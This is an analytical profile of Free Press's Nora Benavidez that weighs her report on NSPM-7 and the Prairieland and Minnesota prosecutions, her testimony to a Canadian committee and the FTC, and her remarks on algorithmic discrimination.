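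- The Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring together federal and local investigators, must investigate political violence, recruitment for it, and the people and organizations that fund it.
- The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on reporting suspicious transactions.
- The Internal Revenue Service must ensure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence, even indirectly.
- The attorney general must make rioting, trespass, civil disorder and organized doxing (publishing people's private details) priorities in domestic terrorism work, and may recommend groups for designation as "domestic terrorist organizations."

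Bondi (2025), in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, sent instructions to all federal prosecutors that December, when she was attorney general.

The most worrying passage is Trump's list of "common threads" behind the violence, which includes anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender," and hostility toward people with traditional views on family and religion. Most of these are lawful opinions. Trump told the attorney general to identify motivations that violent groups share. He did not order anyone to investigate people merely for holding these opinions, but an investigator could easily start from the opinions and go looking for a crime.

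Free Press published *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026) in October 2026, just before the midterm elections. The study calls NSPM-7 "a blueprint to neutralize the administration's opponents" and identifies three hallmarks: the government treats commonplace, constitutionally protected activity as evidence of terrorism, coordinates its agencies to obtain the harshest penalties, and works under a mandate with no limits.

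The last of these goes too far. Trump directed the task forces to investigate "potential Federal crimes," told agencies to follow the law, and tied the designation of groups to the statutory definition of domestic terrorism, which requires acts dangerous to human life. Jindia and Benavidez concede that he created no new powers. But he did not tell investigators to leave peaceful protest alone, and trespass rarely endangers anyone's life. A report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) urged Congress to revoke the memorandum.

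Jindia and Benavidez also object that Trump ignored the far right. They cite FBI and Homeland Security reports that white supremacists have been the deadliest domestic terrorists since 2017. Osibamowo (2026) reports in *The DOJ says it won its first terrorism trial against antifa* that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy research group, counted five left-wing attacks and one right-wing attack in the first half of 2025. Both can be true, since the agencies' reports are about deaths over several years and the center's count is about attacks over six months. The recent figures are a reason for Trump to take left-wing violence seriously, but they are too small to justify ignoring right-wing violence.

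According to the study, Homeland Security officials have investigated more than 150 nonprofits in the name of "election integrity." That passage doesn't name the groups or explain what the investigations involved, which could be anything from reading a website to issuing subpoenas. It's also unclear whether NSPM-7, which concerns political violence, led to the investigations.

Jindia and Benavidez also write that in 2026 the government labeled people who oppose data centers "anti-technology extremists" and added them to a list of threats. They describe the label as covering everyone who objects to a data center, which would be an outrageous way to treat a local planning dispute, but they don't identify the agency or quote its definition. If the label covers only people who threaten to attack a data center, using it would be ordinary police work.

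### The Prairieland and Minnesota prosecutions

The study's main examples are two criminal cases. In the first, at least 11 people went to the Prairieland immigration detention center in Alvarado, Texas, on the night of July 4, 2025. They threw fireworks, slashed a van's tires and sprayed graffiti. When a police officer arrived, Benjamin Song yelled "get to the rifles!" and shot him in the neck, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026). The officer survived. Defense lawyers said the event was a demonstration with fireworks before the shooting started and the defendants had no ties to antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, according to OPB's *8 accused of antifa ties convicted on terrorism charges over shooting* (2026).

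Jurors convicted all nine people who stood trial. They found eight guilty of rioting, using explosives (the fireworks) and providing material support to terrorists. They convicted only Song of attempted murder and acquitted the others who faced that charge, a fact that the Justice Department left out of its announcement but that appears in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Decades-long sentences announced in shooting at Alvarado ICE facility* (2026). Song received 100 years in prison, and the next seven defendants received between 30 and 70. (The total for all 15 people sentenced by July is uncertain. The Justice Department's figures add up to 632 years, counting the 182 in its *Remainder of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced for Terrorist Attack* (2026), while the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *15 defendants get total of 556 years* has the lower number.)

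A case in which someone shot a police officer is a poor example of the government punishing commonplace activity. NSPM-7 can't have prompted the original investigation, since police made most of the arrests more than two months before Trump signed it. But it may have influenced the charges, because the first federal indictment came only about four months before the trial.

Free Press's argument is stronger on some of the evidence. Prosecutors presented anti-police booklets, dark clothing and encrypted messages as signs of a shared antifa ideology. Yet a former Justice Department lawyer told Osibamowo that they did not have to prove antifa existed. Judge Mark Pittman asked why it mattered whether the group was antifa or "the Methodist Women's Auxiliary of Weatherford." Presenting this evidence was not improper in itself, because prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent,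 as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). A former U.S. attorney also told Osibamowo that she didn't think the case broke new ground on the First Amendment.

Of the Prairieland sentences, Daniel Sanchez Estrada's 30 years for hiding evidence is the hardest to defend. The Intercept (2026) reported that jurors convicted him over boxes of radical pamphlets that he moved after his wife, Maricela Rueda, was arrested. Hiding evidence is a crime whatever the papers contain, but the jurors did not convict him of rioting or of supporting terrorists. The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, attributes the sentences' severity partly to a rule that increases punishment in terrorism cases.

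The Minnesota case is a better test of the study's argument. In June 2026, prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiring to impede or injure federal officers during the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. The Justice Department's *15 Members of Direct Action Minnesota* describes trailers and metal obstacles blocking the roads to a federal building, a defendant who drove into an agent's vehicle, and another who told his followers to get their guns. Offenhartz and Vancleave (2026) reported for the Associated Press that prosecutors also accused the group of throwing chunks of ice at federal vehicles.

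These would be crimes if prosecutors prove them. But 11 of the 15 defendants face only the conspiracy charge, and much of the Justice Department's account concerns speech or observation: Signal messages about where agents were, a database of their license plates, and a speaking tour. In a conspiracy case the agreement is the crime, so messages that would be lawful on their own can become the main proof against someone who never touched an agent or a vehicle. U.S. Attorney Daniel Rosen said the defendants were "not being charged for what they said, but what they did," according to Sahan Journal. The jury would have to decide which defendants agreed to use force and which only reported what they saw.

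There is some reason to doubt the prosecutors' judgment, because they had recently dropped several similar cases for lack of evidence and prosecutorial misconduct (News From The States, *Feds charge 15 anti-ICE activists*, 2026). Fourteen of the defendants pleaded not guilty in July (News From The States, *14 Minnesota anti-ICE protesters plead not guilty to federal charges*, 2026), and by October Minnesota's unions were backing them (Sledge, *Trump Wanted Minnesota 15 Case to Be Another Prairieland*, 2026).

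In August, civil liberties and conservative legal groups asked the judge to make prosecutors release documents that might reveal political targeting under a Trump directive, according to MPR News' *Right-leaning groups say MN 15 prosecution violates free speech of anti-ICE activists* (2026). Those documents could provide direct evidence of why the government chose these defendants, which Free Press's study mostly lacks.

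## Her testimony, press commentary and statements on AI

In 2022 and 2023, Benavidez took Free Press's complaints about technology companies to lawmakers and regulators. In late 2025 and early 2026, she discussed the findings of *Chokehold* in newspapers and on podcasts.

### The Canadian testimony

Benavidez testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage on December 7, 2023, the day Free Press released *Big Tech Backslide*. The transcript is dated December 5 because the meeting began that day, broke off and resumed two days later, according to the committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023).

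The committee was studying how technology companies use intimidation to avoid regulation. In its motion for the study, reprinted in *Tech Giants' Intimidation and Subversion Tactics to Evade Regulation*, the committee accused Meta and Google of apparently trying to intimidate Parliament. Much of the dispute was over Bill C-18, a law meant to make the two companies pay news publishers. By December, Meta had removed news from its Canadian services, and Google had offered $100 million in exchange for an exemption.

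Benavidez argued that the companies had responded to years of criticism by making themselves harder to examine. She described three tactics.

The first was cutting off data. Researchers often study a platform through its API, which lets outside software request data. In 2021, Facebook shut out New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political ads. Twitter had made its API too expensive for most researchers. Benavidez added that all the major platforms gave access only to university researchers and demanded advance notice of what those researchers would publish, which let a company turn away projects it disliked.

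Secrecy had hampered her own work on *Empty Promises*. But her claim about "all" the major platforms is sweeping, and her written version, *Testimony of Nora Benavidez, Free Press* (2023), gives no source for it. Facebook also had a privacy argument, because the NYU team collected ads through a browser extension. Benavidez wants companies to guard personal data more closely, so she should give that argument some weight, though the people who installed the extension had volunteered.

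The second tactic was suing critics, and the third was using official power against researchers. Her example was Jim Jordan's demand for documents from academics who study disinformation. She presented this as one of the companies' tactics, although Jordan is a legislator who was also investigating them. She argued that the companies benefited anyway, because "Big tech doesn't have to go after every tech accountability researcher" if fear of Congress makes researchers retreat. That is plausible, but her written source for the retreat is a newspaper article from February 2023, months before the summer she was describing.

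### The lawsuits against researchers

Benavidez named three lawsuits that Elon Musk's company X filed against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the liberal media watchdog Media Matters for America, and the state of California. The cases have had quite different results.

X accused the center of breaking X's terms of service to collect data and of driving away advertisers. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X appealed.

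Media Matters had reported that ads for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. X said Media Matters had manipulated its accounts to produce those pairings. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024 while fighting several legal battles, and that August Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, refused to dismiss X's suit. This is the better example of what Benavidez feared, because a critic can pay heavily for a lawsuit before a court decides whether the criticism was fair.

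In the California case, X challenged a state law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The case doesn't belong on a list of suits "to silence researchers and critics." In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce it. The ruling suggests that her own demand for compulsory transparency could also be open to challenge, because making a company explain what it considers hateful forces it to speak on a political subject. Requiring companies to report plainer facts, such as how many political ads they removed, would probably be easier to defend.

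In her written testimony, Benavidez also accused the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, of having "caved" to Musk's threats in exchange for advertising and other support. She gave no source for the accusation and left it out when she spoke, saying only that Musk had threatened other organizations.

Officials have since used the third tactic she described against Media Matters, one of the same groups. The FTC demanded documents from it in May 2025, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

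### Her demands and her answers to members

Benavidez ended her opening statement with four things Free Press wanted from the U.S. government:

- more transparency from technology companies
- limits on the data they collect, use and keep
- a ban on discriminatory algorithms
- a tax on online advertising, to pay for local, independent, non-commercial journalism

The advertising tax was closest to the committee's concerns, but no member asked her about it. Another witness, Sean Speer of the Canadian news site The Hub, argued against it. He said that whoever hands out such money will tend to favor old news companies over new ones, and that the public may doubt whether the recipients can still hold government to account (House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, 2023). He preferred tax credits for subscribers and donors because readers would then choose which outlets to support.

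That is a good objection to a fund run by officials, but it is weaker where there are too few paying readers to support a newspaper, which is the situation Free Press wants to fix. A third witness, Erik Peinert of the American Economic Liberties Project, also disputed Speer's view that the market was simply adjusting. Peinert blamed much of the publishers' trouble on market power, because Google owns both the tools advertisers use to buy ads and the tools publishers use to sell them.

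Peter Julian, a New Democrat, asked what governments should do about online hate. Benavidez answered with the recommendations in *Big Tech Backslide* and said governments need "better coordination, not less" with the companies.

This was a contentious request while *Murthy v. Missouri* was before the Supreme Court. She proposed no rule for distinguishing a useful warning, such as one about a foreign influence campaign, from pressure to delete lawful posts.

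Julian later asked about his bill to make platforms disclose how their algorithms work. Benavidez supported it and said Free Press Action, the group's advocacy arm, had endorsed a similar U.S. bill from Senator Ed Markey. "Companies often will acquiesce under threat of regulation," she added.

Lisa Hepfner, a Liberal, asked how advertisers discourage particular groups from voting. Benavidez said companies' secrecy made this hard to measure. She said Meta, Twitter and YouTube had targeted Black, Latino and Native American users "with laser-like precision," and that in 2020 users saw warnings about police at polling places.

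There is good evidence that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted Black voters. In the FTC's *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (2022), the transcript of a public forum, the voting scholar Spencer Overton noted that Black Americans were 13% of the population in 2016 but the target of over 38% of the U.S.-focused ads the agency bought. Benavidez's answer blurred the role of the agency, a propaganda outfit that chose the audience and the message, with that of the platforms, which sold it the means to reach that audience.

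Taleeb Noormohamed, another Liberal, asked whether platforms mostly promote right-wing or left-wing content. Benavidez first said the evidence was "anecdotal" at best. She then said users had engaged with far-right and extremist content over six times more than with politically neutral content, and attributed the figure to the NYU researchers. It probably comes from 2021 research at NYU and Université Grenoble Alpes, which compared publishers known for misinformation with trustworthy ones, not far-right sources with neutral ones.

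Engagement also measures what users click, like and share, not how often an algorithm shows them a post. Noormohamed missed this difference and took Benavidez to mean that people see six times more far-right content "being pushed." She had just warned against "making claims we cannot support." Peinert was more careful, saying that the algorithms seem to maximize engagement and that the companies don't appear to care about its politics.

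### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Biographies of Benavidez also mention Congress and the FTC. The appearance before Congress seems to be a virtual roundtable on election disinformation that Carolyn Maloney, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, convened with state officials and election experts on August 11, 2022. According to Free Press (2022), Maloney invited Benavidez to answer questions about how to curb the spread of such disinformation on social media. Free Press called this "expert testimony," but a roundtable is less formal than a hearing, and the evidence for her part in it is the group's own announcement rather than a congressional transcript.

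The FTC transcript contains her remarks from September 8, 2022. The agency was considering rules on "commercial surveillance," its term for the business of collecting, analyzing and selling consumer data. Free Press and 45 other groups had asked for such rules the year before, according to Free Press' *The Proposed FTC Privacy Rulemaking Should Address Discriminatory Data Practices* (2022).

Benavidez spoke to the FTC in a public comment session, where trade associations, professors and private citizens had two minutes each. The FTC's *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Public Forum* lists five consumer advocates on the invited panel, and she was not among them. Free Press accurately says she "appeared," but Just Security overstates her role by saying she "testified" before the agency.

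She used her two minutes to argue that companies' use of data is a civil rights problem, giving one example each from health care, housing and voting. She said these issues "fall squarely within the FTC's authority."

Several other speakers disagreed. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes rules with major economic consequences. Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said the FTC had to prove its case against each practice separately. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress had created the FTC to deal with exactly this kind of industry-wide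 harm.

By Szoka's test, two of Benavidez's examples are fairly strong. Patients can't avoid an algorithm they have never heard of, and people looking for a home can't know which ads they missed. The voting example is harder, because the deceptive posts about voting came from users and advertisers, and a rule against carrying them would regulate political speech. The FTC had not proposed a rule by the time Lina Khan's term as chair ended in January 2025.

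### Essays and interviews

On December 31, 2025, *The New York Times* published Benavidez's essay "I Counted Trump's Censorship Attempts. Here's What I Found," which drew on *Chokehold*. In the passage quoted by Free Press (2025), she wrote that even the worst cases soon fade from public memory, and that they are "clearly meant to overwhelm us" and make people think twice about using their rights. She advised looking for the pattern behind the incidents.

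A list like hers is useful for that, since someone who follows the news daily may forget in December what happened in March. It is weaker evidence of what officials intended. The list would look much the same whether an administration acted against many critics in a year because it planned to exhaust the public or because many officials were each acting on their own grudges.

She also wrote that acts of resistance had weakened Trump's campaign and "contributed to his declining approval ratings." The first claim has some support, including the court rulings she described in *Chokehold*. The effect on his ratings is hard to establish, because ratings also depend on prices, jobs and much else, and people can disapprove of Trump without having noticed his treatment of the press.

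On January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office, she discussed the same report with Lindsay Langholz on a podcast from the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group. The society's *One Year of Trump's Chokehold on Free Speech* (2026) describes the subject as a "year-long assault on free speech."

Benavidez has also appeared on the news program Democracy Now! and contributed to Tech Policy Press and Just Security, two sites read by people who work on technology policy and national security law. Just Security's biography lists *The Washington Post*, *The Atlantic*, CNN and *Rolling Stone* among outlets that have carried her writing or commentary.

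### Statements on AI

The complaint in *Enemies of the State* (October 2026) about the labeling of data center opponents concerned protesters' rights rather than AI itself, though AI runs on computers in data centers.

She spoke more directly about AI to the Canadian committee in December 2023. She complained that changes to privacy policies were giving AI tools access to user data, but did not say which changes she meant, or whether companies would train AI models on the data or only use it to choose what people see. The difference matters because a company can stop using someone's data to pick ads but can't easily remove it from a trained model. Her written version is no clearer, because the footnote to this complaint cites two articles about the congressional investigation of the January 6 attack.

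She also asked lawmakers to prohibit discrimination by platforms that use AI tools to target users, and to make companies report the results of their AI decision-making tools. She focused on how companies were already using AI. She did not repeat to the committee the warning in *Big Tech Backslide* about fabricated images and recordings, or discuss whether advanced AI might escape human control.

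Her FTC remarks in September 2022 show most clearly what she means by a discriminatory algorithm. One example was software that many American hospitals used to allocate care. She said Black patients were less likely than equally sick white patients to be "referred to hospitals." She was probably describing a 2019 study in *Science*, though the referrals in that study were to programs that give extra help to patients with complex needs, not to hospitals. The software used a patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input.

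Her other example was Meta's advertising system, which she said had shown Black users fewer housing ads, or none. She said Meta had admitted to discriminatory practices when it settled a Justice Department lawsuit. A settlement is not in itself an admission, so she should have cited the admission if there was one.

The problem she described is real, though, and hard for victims to prove. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology explained at the same forum that ad systems favor people who have responded to similar ads before. People who had fewer opportunities in the past therefore see fewer now and struggle to show that they would have answered an ad they never saw.

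That is a good argument for making companies test their systems, but speakers at the forum disagreed about who should do it. Jonathan Pincus, who writes a newsletter on privacy, wanted independent audits and objected to letting companies like Facebook assess their own algorithms. Evangelos Razis of Workday, which sells software to employers, thought it was too early to require outside audits because technical standards were still developing. He wanted companies to assess the risks of high-risk systems themselves before using them. Benavidez did not choose between these approaches in her remarks. But she told the Canadian committee that technology companies "cannot be trusted to govern themselves," and regulators would have to trust a company's word if the law required only its own assessment.
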